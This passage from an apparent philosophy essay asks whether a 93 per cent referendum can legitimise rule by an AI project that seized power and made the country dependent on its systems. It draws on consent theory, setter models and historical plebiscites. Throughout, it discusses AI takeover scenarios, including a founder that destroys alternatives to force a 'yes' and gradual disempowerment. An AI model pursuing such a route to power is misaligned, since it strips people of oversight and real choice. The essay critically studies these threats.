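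Rival developers are a more immediate reason for doubt. If several projects stay close in capability, none can dominate, and a country that rejects one could turn to another. Stanger reports that a chip announced by NVIDIA and Microsoft in May 2026 lets a home computer run an AI model nearly as good as the best available. Widely available models would make it easier to replace a project's systems, although the company that supplies the software may still control what it does. Competing projects could also all be beyond the control of the people they govern.

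AI may also advance or spread slowly. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues for taking uninterrupted technological progress for granted. If progress stopped, people might keep enough of the work and the understanding to be able to reject the order. Slow change would give them more time to notice what they were losing, but would not by itself make the loss reversible.

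Very slow change also makes the idea of ratification itself hard to apply. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario set in about 2049 in which citizens still vote and governments still pass budgets, but AI makes the real decisions, though nobody has seized power. Rost describes how this could happen lawfully, with legislatures handing over one task after another because the AI does each of them better. Since the old rules would authorize every step, there would be no founding in the sense used here, and no obvious moment to hold a referendum. A country could end up as dependent as the one in version B without anyone having done anything that needed to be ratified.

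## Does consent require an alternative?

In *Of the Original Contract*, David Hume described a man whom sailors carry aboard a ship while he is asleep. When he wakes at sea, he can either obey the captain or leap into the ocean and drown. He stays on board, but Hume thought it absurd to say that he freely consents to the captain's authority.

Hume rejected the idea that people tacitly consent to a government just by living in its territory. He argued that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on each day's wages has no free choice to leave, so his staying does not show consent. Hume also thought that staying could express consent only if a person believed his allegiance was a matter of choice, and that most people born under a government believe they owe it allegiance by birth.

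Another of Hume's examples is closer to the test case. A usurper banishes the king and rules for ten or twelve years, with troops so well disciplined that nobody rebels or even murmurs. Hume clearly thinks that people who hate the usurper in their hearts have not consented just because they have to live under him. But the usurper never holds a vote, and the project does. To match version B, the captain would have to ask the passenger to accept his command, and promise to honour a "no" by putting him over the side. A passenger who then says yes has done more than stay on board, but it is harder to say whether he has consented.

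### Simmons's five conditions

Answers usually start from the account of tacit consent that Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, built around a board meeting. The chairman announces that the next meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, so the members have consented by their silence and now have to come on Tuesday. Simmons sets five conditions that silence must meet to count as consent.

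| Condition | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| People know that their consent is in question | Met | Met |
| They have a reasonable time to object, and know how | Met | Met |
| They know when that time ends | Met | Doubtful |
| Objecting is reasonably easy | Met | Met |
| Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences | Met | Not met |

The conditions apply most directly to citizens who stayed at home on polling day, but Simmons requires all consent to be voluntary, including spoken or written consent. The people's obedience in the five years before the referendum was not consent in either version, because nobody had asked them anything and so the first condition was not met.

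Philosophers disagree about how closely people must be listening to consent. In *Unintentional Consent*, Edward imagines a board member who daydreams through the chairman's announcement. Edward thinks the member may still have consented, because he was responsible for not paying attention. Simmons thinks it absurd that anyone could give binding consent without meaning to. He also denies that voting in ordinary elections is consent to the political system, since most voters don't intend to give such consent, though he allows that special arrangements could make it so. A referendum on whether the project should rule looks like such an arrangement.

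The third condition is doubtful in version B because the real deadline fell before the vote. Everybody knew when the polls closed, but returning to the old constitution had become infeasible at some earlier point, perhaps when the last hospital lost the ability to work without the project's systems. Nobody announced that deadline, and probably nobody noticed it.

Simmons illustrates the last condition with a chairman who asks objectors to signal their dissent by cutting off an arm, and another who is also the local magistrate and puts them in prison. Silence at those meetings does not count as consent. Version B seems to fail in the same way, since a "no" result brings collapse. However, the ballot is secret and one "no" vote among millions would not change the result, so each voter can object without risk to herself. If Simmons's condition concerned only that risk, version B would pass.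 But the condition also has to cover what would happen if the objectors won. Otherwise, a conqueror could threaten to burn a city unless it voted for him, and claim afterwards that no single voter had run any risk.

Treating consent as individual also causes trouble for version A. Simmons writes in *Consent* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998) that a majority's authority over other people seems to depend on their own earlier consent to majority rule. The seven per cent who voted no in version A may have accepted majority rule under the old constitution, but the project did not hold its referendum under that constitution. On Simmons's view, then, even a free vote gives the project authority only over the people who voted yes.

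Simmons admits that the fifth condition is the most open to dispute. One could say that the frightened board member gives "genuine but nonbinding" consent. Simmons doubts that the choice of words matters much, because the board member owes nothing under either description.

### Consent from fear

Hobbes thought that a promise made out of fear is binding, at least where no law forbids people to keep it. In his view, a prisoner who promises a ransom for his life has to pay it, because he got his life in return. Hobbes saw nothing unusual in this, since he thought that even people who set up a sovereign by agreement do so because they fear one another.

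Hobbes holds that a conqueror's right comes from the promise of the conquered, not from victory alone. He can therefore explain what the referendum adds to five years of obedience, which is difficult for others who think that votes without alternatives can bind. On his account, the passenger who says yes to the captain has taken on an obligation that the silent passenger may not have.

Locke took the opposite view. In the *Second Treatise of Government* he imagines a robber who breaks into a house and, with a dagger at the owner's throat, makes him sign away his estate. Locke thinks the signature gives the robber no title, and that an unjust conqueror likewise gains none from forced submission. He and Hobbes disagree less about fear than about what people had a right to before the threat. In Hobbes's state of nature everyone has a right to everything, so an enemy who spares a prisoner gives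 him something. Locke's householder already had a right to both his life and his house, so the robber is only offering to let him keep part of what was already his.

The test case fits Locke's description better, because the country had laws and a constitution before the takeover. Even Hobbes thought that a man who promises money to a thief inside a state has to pay only until the civil law releases him, and the old courts would presumably have released the voters in version B. A Hobbesian can reply that those courts lost their authority when the project won, and that the project's law now decides which promises are valid. But then any conqueror could validate the submission he had extorted.

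Hobbes was right that frightened people still make decisions, but he didn't distinguish acting intentionally from acting voluntarily. Carbonell's *Intentional is not voluntary* discusses the philosopher John Hyman's argument that someone who consents because of a grave enough threat acts knowingly and intentionally but not voluntarily, because her action is due to compulsion and not to choice. The passenger who says yes means it, but it doesn't follow that the captain can rely on his consent.

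### Staying willingly

People can accept something they could not have refused for reasons other than fear. Locke, in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, imagines a man who wakes in a locked room with a friend he has been longing to see. The man is delighted and prefers staying to leaving, so Locke concludes that he stays willingly, even though he couldn't leave.

Puryear (2019), in *Consent by Residence*, uses this example to defend the old idea that Hume attacked. Critics such as Klosko (1991), in *Reformist Consent and Political Obligation*, reject any scheme that makes people consent or leave, because such a choice is coercive. Puryear replies that the difficulty of leaving would matter only if it were the reason people stayed. He thinks the great majority of Americans stay because they want to, like the man in the locked room, and guesses that fewer than ten per cent would go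 if they could. He contrasts this majority with the philosopher Michael Otsuka's example of someone who climbs a tree only to escape a flood, and so acts under duress.

Puryear's account would divide the 93 per cent in version B into two groups, and count only the first as acting voluntarily. The first group likes living under the project and would have chosen it over a working alternative. The second, like the woman who climbs the tree, voted for it because they had no working alternative. Puryear also excludes people whose wishes result from brainwashing or similar manipulation, which would put many of the votes in version C in doubt.

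It is less clear that the people in the first group have consented. Puryear's two examples of someone consenting without intending to both include a way out. At a port in Barbados, he walks past a sign saying that anyone who enters the terminal consents to a search. At a party, the host announces that guests who stay past ten o'clock agree to help pay for the cleaning, and one guest loses track of time. Puryear says it matters in the second case that nobody stopped the guest from leaving. The man in the locked room could not leave. If a notice on the wall had said that staying counted as agreeing to pay rent, he could fairly answer that he had no way to decline, and enjoying the company would not mean he had agreed.

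Simmons distinguishes consent as an attitude of approval from consent as an act that changes what people have a right to do. Either can occur without the other. Hume made a similar observation about the settlement of 1688, when a parliamentary majority of about seven hundred changed the succession to the crown for nearly ten million people. He did not doubt that most of them accepted the change willingly, but he denied that it had been left to their choice.

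However, consent can sometimes be valid even though a refusal would have failed. Suppose a man secretly decides to keep his boat in his neighbour's yard for the winter, whatever she says. He asks her anyway, and she gladly agrees. Her agreement still gives him permission, and she could not accuse him of trespassing if she later learned of his plan. The example adapts a well-known argument about moral responsibility that Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. Frankfurt imagined a man who decides on his own to do something, unaware that somebody else stood ready to make him do it if he wavered. The man is responsible for his action, though he could not have avoided it, because the other person played no part in it.

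Version A would be a case of this kind if the project had secretly planned to ignore a defeat. Voters who gladly said yes would still have consented, although the project would deserve no credit for asking. In a later essay that Puryear quotes, Simmons agrees that people can freely consent to an arrangement when they have no viable option. But he says that consent does not normally bind people who give it only because they have no option, especially where others have removed the options "precisely in order to compel consent".

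A voter in version B who has thought about the project's rule, wants it and votes for it has consented, even without an alternative. Consent is in doubt for voters who said yes only to avoid collapse.

### The only operation that can save her

Consent does not always require an acceptable alternative. Suppose a patient will die within days unless a surgeon operates, and no other treatment exists. She would much rather not have the operation, but she signs the form. If consent always required an acceptable alternative, hers would be invalid, and the surgeon would commit an assault by saving her life. Doctors could not get valid consent from the patients who most need their help. Almost nobody would accept these conclusions.

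The patient's consent counts partly because a refusal would have been effective. In English and American law, a competent adult can turn down treatment even if she will die without it, and the surgeon has to respect her decision. Rejection is still not fully feasible for her, because she could not bear the fallback, but it seems to be enough that the surgeon would respect a refusal. If the project in version B would sincerely step aside after losing the vote, its supporters can say that the voters are in her position.

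But the patient is agreeing to one operation on her own body, after which the surgeon's authority over her ends, while the voters are agreeing to a government with no fixed end, and on behalf of the people who voted no. The surgeon also did not make her ill, whereas the AI imposed the order that the voters are ratifying.

Suppose a surgeon has poisoned a patient and is the only person who can perform the operation that would save her. She would be wise to sign the consent form, and her signature would still permit him to operate, which he plainly ought to do. But if he also refused to start until she signed over her house, she could take the house back as soon as she recovered. She gave both signatures under the same threat of death, but only the first is valid, because he already owed her the operation and had no right to demand anything for it.

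Something similar may be true of the yes votes in version B. They can permit the project to keep running the hospitals and food deliveries, because people need these services and the project owes it to them to continue, having made itself indispensable. It is much harder to see how votes cast only to keep the hospitals open could also give the project a right to make laws, levy taxes and punish people.

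### When is a choice voluntary?

The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti has the most widely discussed account of such choices. She defines a choice as non-voluntary if a person makes it because she believes her alternatives are unacceptable, as judged by an objective standard, perhaps of well-being. Colburn (2008) repeats her two examples in *The Concept of Voluntariness*. Daisy wants to leave a desert city but stays because she would die crossing the desert. She is free to leave, since nobody prevents her, but she does not stay voluntarily. Wendy lives contentedly in a city behind a fence that she could never cross. She isn't free to leave, but she stays voluntarily, because the fence is not her reason for staying.

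Under a sincere project in version B, citizens are in the same position as Daisy in her city. Nobody prevents them from voting no, but those who vote yes because they fear collapse do so non-voluntarily.

By the same definition, the patient who signs for the only operation also chooses non-voluntarily. Her case would refute Olsaretti's account if it were meant to settle when consent gives permission, but Olsaretti is mainly concerned with when people can fairly be made to bear the burdens of their choices. She argues that they can't if they chose as they did because they had no acceptable alternative. For the patient, this sensibly implies that the surgeon may operate but may not hold her to whatever price he named while she was dying. For version B, it suggests that the project cannot answer later complaints about its rule by telling people that they voted for it.

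Colburn refines the account with an example of two bank managers. Hilda opens the safe for a robber because she believes his gun is loaded, though it is empty. Grace believes the gun is empty and opens the safe because she dislikes her employers, though this time it is loaded. Colburn concludes that Grace acts voluntarily and Hilda does not, because voluntariness depends on a person's reason for acting, including her mistaken beliefs. In the test case, people in version A could therefore vote non-voluntarily if the project had convinced them that the old constitution no longer worked.

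Colburn also says that an option does not become unacceptable merely because another is far better. In version A, life under the project might be so comfortable that the old constitution looks dismal by comparison, but people could bear to return to it, so their votes would still be voluntary. Moreover, a choice is non-voluntary only if a person makes it solely because the alternatives are unacceptable. A voter in version B who fears collapse but also thinks the project governs justly still votes voluntarily. Such voters would be very hard to count, since people who vote only out of fear mark the ballot in the same way.

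The two philosophers disagree about whether moral reasons can make a choice non-voluntary. Colburn thinks that only serious harm to the chooser, or to people whose well-being she treats as her own, can do so. Otherwise, a strong swimmer who saves a drowning baby because doing nothing would be unacceptable would be acting non-voluntarily. Olsaretti, in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, a reply to Colburn's paper of the same name, argues that the moral character of the options should count as well. The two views may disagree about some voters in Version B. A farmer with her own well and a full barn might survive the collapse easily, and vote yes because thousands of strangers in the cities would not. Colburn would probably say that she votes voluntarily, while Olsaretti's view leaves room to deny it. Colburn's view has the awkward result that the voters whom the project may hold to their votes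 are the most public-spirited ones.

### Who removed the alternative?

In Olsaretti's account, whether a choice is voluntary does not depend on how the alternatives disappeared. She holds that a man who hands over his money at gunpoint and a worker who takes any wage to avoid severe hardship choose non-voluntarily for the same reason. Econlib's *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable* objects that, on her account, people can be forced without anybody forcing them.

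Robert Nozick, the libertarian philosopher, had proposed a test that avoids this. Other people's actions always limit what a person can choose. He held that whether these limits make a choice non-voluntary depends on whether the other people had a right to act as they did. If everyone a man would like to marry has chosen somebody else, and he marries the only woman left, he still marries voluntarily, because the others were entitled to choose as they did.

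In *Freedom, Force and Choice*, Olsaretti (1998) rejects this definition of voluntariness. Her objection is strong from the chooser's side. Daisy is just as stuck whether the desert is natural or somebody unlawfully diverted the river, so it is strange to call her staying voluntary in only one of those cases. The definition works better as a test of what the other party may claim. Suppose a robber demands a thousand dollars and the victim borrows it from a passer-by. She has no more choice about the loan than about the robbery, but she can demand the money back from the robber and still owes it to the passer-by.

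Read this way, the test also avoids circularity. The reasoning would be circular if the vote were needed to show that the project had a right to act, and that right were needed to show that the vote counted. This problem does not arise in the test case, because the project had no authority under the old rules when it removed the alternatives. It returns only if the project's defenders claim that the project had a moral right to take over that did not depend on those rules.

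**If the founder destroyed the fallback**, it is like the surgeon who poisoned his patient. It can't cite the yes votes of people who feared collapse as a reason why they must obey. This holds most clearly if it dismantled the old institutions to make a "no" unthinkable, the case Simmons singles out. Many founders would have no such plan. They might simply have replaced clumsy systems with better ones until nobody could work the old ones. Such a founder's intentions look fairly innocent, but it had no right to rebuild a country that nobody had put in its charge. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, a paper on how states should use digital systems, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that a decision which prevents later generations from contesting it is not fully legitimate, whatever its purpose.

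They also say that consent under such systems would require the practical capacity to understand and shape them. Without it there is only "the appearance of consent produced by the absence of alternatives". A destructive founder could therefore do something short of restoring the fallback, because people who can't live without its systems might still gain real control over how it runs them.

The case changes if the old state had collapsed before the project moved in, and the project's systems were the first to bring food back to the shops. This founder has not wronged the voters by taking away their alternative, and they are much closer to the ordinary patient. Hume thought the Romans were sincerely grateful to Augustus, even though he had taken power by violence, because their empire had become too unwieldy for the republic to govern.

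A founder who did not cause people's lack of alternatives can still take advantage of it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists exploitation and unfair bargaining advantage, along with coercion, as things that make consent involuntary. Puryear defends consent without alternatives, but agrees that someone in dire straits who accepts rescue on condition that she joins a criminal enterprise does not join it voluntarily. Much therefore depends on what the founder asks for. A vote to let the project run supplies while the country rebuilds its own institutions looks binding, but if people would starve without the supplies, their vote for permanent rule looks like a drowning man's agreement to the demands of a boat owner who has a duty to rescue him, even though the owner did not throw him in.

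**If the founder destroyed the fallback to avert a disaster**, both descriptions fit to some extent. Suppose the old government's systems were about to release a deadly pathogen, and the project could prevent this only by disabling them, along with most of what they supported. Colburn discusses Aristotle's example of sailors who throw cargo overboard to save their ship in a storm. The sailors did nothing blameworthy, but they could not charge the merchants for the goods that survived, or claim that the merchants had agreed to sail with them from then on. An emergency can justify removing an alternative without giving those who removed it any new authority.

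A founder with this excuse should be able to show that the disaster was real, though this may be hard to check if the founder holds all the records. The excuse also weakens with time, because the emergency explains why there was no alternative in the first week but not why there is still none after five years, unless the founder has been trying to rebuild one. The same applies to a founder that discovered the fallback was gone. If either could have restored an alternative and chose not to, it is responsible for the lack of one on polling day.

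### How the law handles it

Courts have faced a small-scale version of this problem when someone receives work they can't return. In *Sumpter v Hedges* (1898), a builder agreed to put up two houses and stables on the defendant's land, but ran out of money and left them half finished. The defendant completed them, and the English Court of Appeal held that he did not have to pay for the builder's unfinished work. Using the buildings did not show that he had accepted them, because they stood on his land and he had no choice about keeping them. He did have to pay for the loose materials the builder had left behind, since he could have chosen not to use those.

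The Privy Council reasoned the same way in *Forman v The Liddesdale* (1900). A steamer's repairers had departed from their contract and done work the owner had not authorised. The owner took the ship back and sold it. This did not amount to approving the work, because he could have refused the repairs only by giving up his ship.

These decisions suggest that five years of using the project's hospitals and shops would show nothing about acceptance. They do not settle what a yes vote shows, because neither owner had expressly agreed to the work. One uncomfortable result is that the landowner in *Sumpter v Hedges* got valuable work for nothing. The Law Commission for England and Wales recommended in 1983 that people in his position should normally pay for the benefit, but Parliament never acted on this. Such a payment would be based on fairness rather than any supposed agreement by the owner.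 People who had benefited from the project's rule might likewise owe it something without owing it obedience.

American contract law deals with express agreement. Under section 175 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of the subject, a person can cancel a contract if the other party's improper threat induced them to agree and left them no reasonable alternative. They cannot cancel merely because the bargain was hard, or if they could reasonably have done something else. If the threat came from an outsider, the contract stands as long as the other party acted in good faith, did not know about the threat, and gave something of value or relied on the deal. The passer-by who lent money to the robbery victim can therefore collect.

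Whether version B involves a threat depends on what the project says would follow a defeat. If collapse would follow no matter what the project did, telling voters so is a warning. But if the project could manage a slow handover, which might be bearable, and instead announces that it will switch everything off the next morning, it is threatening the voters, even if the announcement sounds respectful of their decision.

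Treaties are the closest of the three examples to a founding, because whole peoples have to live with the result. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) gives no legal effect to consent obtained by coercing a state's representative (article 51), and it voids treaties procured by the threat or use of force in violation of the principles of the United Nations Charter (article 52). Under article 52, a treaty's validity therefore depends on whether the force was lawful, as it would under Nozick's test, and not only on how little choice the weaker side had. The article also leaves out most economic pressure. Some states wanted to include it, but the conference that adopted the convention only condemned such pressure in a separate declaration. A trade ban like the one the Senate passed against Rhode Island would probably fall outside the article.

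Under article 45, a state loses the right to challenge a treaty that resulted from error, fraud or the corruption of a representative if it has since accepted the treaty, expressly or by its conduct. The rule does not cover coercion, which falls under articles 51 and 52, so a state that has complied with a coerced treaty for decades without objecting can still claim that it is void.

The International Law Commission, which drafted the articles, explained the reason in its 1966 commentary. A state that has escaped the threat might want to keep the treaty, and the Commission thought it should make that decision as the legal equal of the other side. In the Commission's view, a state that kept the terms would in effect be concluding a new treaty, and the old one would stay void. The state's approval would therefore take effect only from that point on.

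A country is not a party to a treaty with its own government, so the convention does not apply to the test case. By the Commission's reasoning, though, a referendum in year five of version B comes too early. The people would first have to be able to manage without the project. A yes vote after that could begin an agreement with it.

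## What does a yes vote show when the fallback is bad or missing?

A vote can be good evidence of what people think even if it binds no one. The 93 per cent in the test case is good evidence only if most people who dislike the project's rule would have voted no, which depends on the fallback. Political scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mainly through votes on school budgets.

### A single offer

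Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, describe an official, such as a school superintendent, who alone decides which budget to put to the voters. If a majority approves it, it takes effect. Otherwise, spending goes to a level the law has already set, which could be last year's budget or zero.

The median voter is the one with as many voters wanting more than she does as wanting less. When two candidates compete for office, each does best by offering what she wants. The superintendent has no competitor, so he only has to offer her something she likes at least as much as the fallback.

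Suppose every possible outcome lies on a line from 0 to 100. The median voter's favourite point is m. The proposer's favourite, S, lies above m, and the fallback, r, lies below it. If the median voter cares only about how far the outcome is from m, she will accept anything up to the point that is as far above m as r is below it. That point is m + (m − r), or 2m − r. The proposer has no reason to go past his own favourite, so the best offer he can win with is:

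min(S, 2m − r)

Take m = 50 and S = 100, and assume that a voter who is indifferent votes yes.

| Fallback (r) | Best winnable offer | Distance from the median voter's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 10 |
| 20 | 80 | 30 |
| 0 | 100 | 50 |

The median voter votes yes every time. Her yes to 100 shows that she likes it at least as much as the fallback of 0, but she would have rejected it if the fallback had been 40, or even 20.

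The formula assumes that people mind getting too much and getting too little equally. Romer and Rosenthal proved without this assumption that, as long as the fallback is below what the median voter wants, a worse fallback never leads to a smaller approved budget. They give the example of a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more money the department can get for the new one, and if the old one is bad enough, voters will approve a sum that every one of them thinks is too large. A referendum can therefore pass even if nobody who voted yes likes the terms.

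The model also implies, oddly, that voters may be better off if an official can levy a modest tax without asking them than if he needs their approval for any tax, because under the stricter rule a "no" leaves them with no service at all. Romer and Rosenthal used this to criticise proposals in Congress that would have made federal programmes start again from zero every five years. They thought the threat of zero could strengthen the agencies running programmes that most people would hate to lose. A sunset clause could likewise strengthen an AI-founded order if nobody could live with what came after the order expired.

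### The schools of Oregon

Oregon was a good test because its constitution tied each school district's fallback to its 1916 tax base, plus six per cent a year. Decades later, some districts could run their schools on that amount and others had almost nothing, for reasons that had little to do with what their voters wanted.

Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, report that models of school spending worked better when they included the fallback. Officials had most power where the fallback was too low to keep the schools open. In some districts voters rejected the budget and the schools closed for several months. Officials could also hold another vote after a rejection. Of 111 districts that voted on budgets in 1971, 69 passed one at the first attempt, 25 at the second, 13 at the third and four at the fourth. More than a third of the districts rejected a budget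 at least once, but all of them approved one by the end of the year.

In 1987 Oregon raised the fallback to at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. The change supports the model better than a comparison of rich and poor districts could, because it altered the fallback in the same state within a few years. However, a school budget matters much less than a constitution, and no superintendent had closed the schools in order to ask for more money.

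Romer and Rosenthal assume that the law fixes the fallback and the proposer cannot change it. But the project in version B created its own fallback by making the country dependent on its systems. In the model, a founder with that power would lower r until 2m − r reached S, and could then get everything it wanted. A founder who instead kept the old constitution in working order would give up bargaining power, which would be some evidence of good faith even before the vote.

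A decent fallback protects people less if the founder can keep making proposals. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a legislature whose chair can make one proposal after another, adapting each to whatever passed before. The chair gets her favourite outcome whatever the starting policy, even though the legislators look ahead and she cannot make binding promises about later proposals. This requires a condition the paper calls manipulability, which means roughly that there is always some further change that would please both the chair and a majority. The condition fails when policies lie on a single line, because no majority will move away from m once policy is there. But it holds in many richer settings, such as dividing money among groups, and a constitution covers far more than one line can represent. A project in version A that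 held a small referendum every month might therefore get much further than one that held a single vote.

### Why a bad fallback can produce a landslide

If proposers always asked for as much as they could get, their proposals would barely pass. Ladha and colleagues argue that if such a proposer were a superintendent who knew exactly what voters wanted, the yes vote should be very close to 50 per cent. The 93 per cent yes vote in the test case therefore needs explaining.

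In version A, a yes vote probably means the project proposed something close to what most people wanted. In version B, it could also mean the fallback was so bad that the project could propose its own favourite and still get more votes than it needed.

Suppose that voters' favourite points are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that each voter thinks collapse would be as bad as an outcome 93 points from her favourite. The project proposes 100. Everyone whose favourite is above 7 votes yes, so the proposal gets 93 per cent of the vote, although the average voter is 50 points from what she wants. If the fallback were 40 instead of collapse, only voters with favourites above 70 would prefer 100, and the proposal would get 30 per cent.

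Once the fallback is bad enough for the project to get S, making it worse enlarges the majority but doesn't improve the project's terms. A founder who cared only about power could stop at that point, but one who wanted to impress foreign governments with the result would have a reason to make the fallback even worse.

Rhode Island's 1790 vote on the Constitution was close even though the state had a bad fallback, partly because the other states had already settled the text, so nobody could adjust the offer for Rhode Island.

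### What 93 per cent reveals about opinion

Call people *supporters* if they would choose the project over an alternative they could bear, and *opponents* if they would not. Let s be the share of supporters among those who vote, p the chance that a supporter votes yes, q the chance that an opponent does, and y the share of yes votes. Then:

y = ps + q(1 − s), so s = (y − q) / (p − q)

Suppose 98 per cent of supporters vote yes in both versions, and the rest misread the ballot or want to send a message. In version A, 20 per cent of opponents also vote yes, perhaps because they are tired of upheaval. In version B, 88 per cent of opponents vote yes, and the rest either doubt that a no vote would lead to collapse or would rather risk it. These rates are invented, but they illustrate how much the fallback can affect opponents' votes.

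| Yes vote | Implied support in version A | Implied support in version B |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 92% | 40% |
| 93% | 94% | 50% |
| 94% | 95% | 60% |

In version A the result is a good measure of support, even if the assumption about opponents is wrong. If 30 per cent of opponents voted yes instead of 20, implied support would fall only from 94 to 93 per cent. In version B, a one-point change in the vote moves the estimate by ten points, and a small error in the assumption also has a large effect. Implied support would be 62 per cent if 85 per cent of opponents voted yes, and 38 per cent if 90 per cent did. If 93 per cent did, the result could occur with no supporters at all. An observer of version B could not say whether the project had majority support, because they would not know the rate to within five points.

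Each no vote in version B is more informative than each yes vote. If half the voters are supporters, a yes vote raises the chance that the voter is a supporter only from 50 to 53 per cent, while a no vote raises the chance that the voter is an opponent from 50 to 86 per cent. The seven per cent who vote no are a lot of people in a whole country, and it would be worth finding out where they live and what they object to, as long as someone other than the project does it.

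The calculation means that anyone who wants to know how many people support the project in version B has to find out some way other than the vote. The vote isn't necessarily false, since half the country may well support the project, and some of the people who fear collapse may also be supporters.

### Staying at home, fear and fraud

Romer and Rosenthal's model assumes that everybody votes, that the proposer knows what voters want and that voters know what the fallback is. In *The Setter Model*, Rosenthal (2012) later admitted that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". Several things the model leaves out matter for ratification.

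People can refuse by not voting. Suppose all the supporters in version A vote but only a third of the opponents do. The 93 per cent would then correspond to 83 per cent support in the whole population instead of 94. Boycotts can also inflate a "no", as the Federalist boycott did in Rhode Island in 1788.

Fear of punishment makes opponents more likely to vote yes. A secret ballot reduces this fear if people believe it is secret. It doesn't reduce the fear that a no result would cause collapse, because the result depends on the total, not on who cast which vote. Fraudulent results don't reflect the ballots, so no assumption about voters can make them evidence of support.

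Voters can also be wrong about the fallback. Ladha and colleagues found that Oregon's voters seemed not to notice much of the money the state gave their schools. They therefore thought a "no" would leave the schools poorer than it really would, and officials got larger budgets as a result. In version B, voters need to know whether a "no" would bring collapse, and the project has most of the information. The project might sincerely expect collapse and still be wrong, because it has never had a reason to find out how well people would manage without it.

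### Five votes held after the fact

Governments have often acted first and asked voters later. Two of the five votes below, Britain's and Spain's, were on memberships that governments had lawfully entered into, so neither vote ratified a founding in the sense used here. They are useful for comparison because a "no" was a real possibility.

| Vote | Question | Fallback | Official result |
|---|---|---|---|
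| France, result announced February 1800 | Accept the constitution written after Napoleon Bonaparte's coup? | None stated, and the constitution was already in force | 3,011,007 to 1,562 |
| France, 20–21 December 1851 | Keep Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte in power and let him write a constitution? | A new assembly, on his own promise | About 7.4 million to 640,000 |
| Britain, 5 June 1975 | Stay in the European Community? | Leaving after two and a half years | 67% yes |
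| Spain, 12 March 1986 | Stay in NATO on the government's terms? | Probably leaving, though the vote was advisory | 57% yes, leaving out blank ballots |
| Crimea, 16 March 2014 | Join Russia, or restore the 1992 constitution within Ukraine? | The other option, with no choice of leaving things as they were | 97% for joining Russia |

Napoleon took power in November 1799 and put his new constitution into force on 25 December, before the voting had finished. Men voted by signing their names in public registers. In the 1970s the historian Claude Langlois found that the interior ministry, under Napoleon's brother Lucien, had roughly doubled the yes vote. Only about one and a half million men had voted yes, and most eligible voters had not taken part. Staying away was the only safe way to decline, which may be why the ministry added so many votes to an already overwhelming result.

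Louis-Napoleon, Napoleon's nephew, offered something closer to a choice. He was the elected president, but the constitution barred him from a second consecutive term, and on 2 December 1851 he seized full power. He promised that if he lost the vote later that month, he would call a new assembly and return his mandate to it. By the time of the vote, his troops had put down risings in Paris and the provinces, much of the country was under martial law, and the police had arrested thousands of opponents, so few people could have trusted the promise. The Catholic politician Charles de Montalembert urged a "yes", arguing that voting no meant siding with socialist revolution, which he saw as the fallback instead of a new assembly.

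Louis-Napoleon won 92 per cent, almost the same as the project's result in the test case, but in his case there is an earlier result to compare it with. In December 1848 he had won the presidency in a contested election with about 74 per cent. If his support was the same three years later, and 98 per cent of his supporters voted yes, about 75 per cent of his opponents must have voted yes too. This estimate is rough, because his support may have changed and many opponents stayed at home. It suggests that a large majority can come partly from real support and partly from the lack of an alternative, and that an earlier free election may be the best way to tell how much comes from each.

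Britain joined the European Community in January 1973 without a referendum. A new government renegotiated some of the terms and let voters decide in 1975 whether to stay, and the prime minister, Harold Wilson, promised to accept the result. Voters chose to stay, but the vote could have gone the other way. Ministers campaigned on both sides, and polls a few months earlier had put leaving ahead. Still, joining first had changed the question, since someone who would have voted against joining in 1972 might reasonably have thought in 1975 that leaving was not worth the trouble. Britain did vote to leave in 2016, after 43 years of membership. Leaving took until January 2020 and was very expensive, but the country could bear the cost.

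Spain's government took the country into NATO in 1982. The Socialist leader Felipe González had opposed this and promised a referendum, but by the time he held it he was prime minister and wanted to stay in. Polls suggested that he would lose. To win over doubters, he offered terms that included no nuclear weapons on Spanish soil and fewer American troops. He also made the fallback, leaving NATO, look worse by asking who would manage the consequences of a "no". Romer and Rosenthal's model predicts such concessions when the fallback is bearable, because a proposer who might lose has to move towards the voters. The main conservative party favoured NATO but told its supporters to abstain, so the result may understate how many Spaniards wanted to stay.

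When Crimea voted on joining Russia, Russian forces had controlled the peninsula since the end of February 2014. Voters could choose to join Russia or to restore Crimea's 1992 constitution and remain part of Ukraine. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, explained in its opinion *Ukraine* that these were alternatives. Voters could not reject both, so they could not vote to keep the existing arrangement, autonomy under the Ukrainian constitution then in force.

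The Venice Commission concluded that Ukraine's constitution did not allow a local vote on secession, and that Crimea could at most have held an advisory vote on greater autonomy. It also found that conditions in Crimea did not allow a vote that met European democratic standards, and that serious negotiations among everyone concerned should have come first. The United Nations General Assembly declared on 27 March that the referendum had no validity.

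Opinion polls give some support to the Crimean result but also reason to doubt it. In February 2014, a Ukrainian survey found that about 41 per cent of people in Crimea wanted Ukraine and Russia to unite in a single state, which was not quite the question on the ballot. In April, after annexation, the Pew Research Center found that 91 per cent of Crimeans thought the vote had been free and fair. Support for joining Russia had probably grown in between, as the government in Kyiv fell and the alternative looked more frightening, but people also had new reasons to be careful about what they told pollsters. A majority may really have wanted to join, but the 97 per cent vote does not establish that, because no choice open to voters would have removed the soldiers.

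Of the five votes, Britain's and Spain's could have gone the other way. France's in 1851 could have only if Louis-Napoleon had kept an improbable promise, and those of 1800 and 2014 could not. The two votes that governments could have lost produced majorities of 57 and 67 per cent, while the other three produced 92 per cent or more. Five hand-picked cases prove little, particularly as the lopsided votes also involved soldiers and arrests, but they suggest that a very large majority is a reason to ask further questions.

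### How often voters say no

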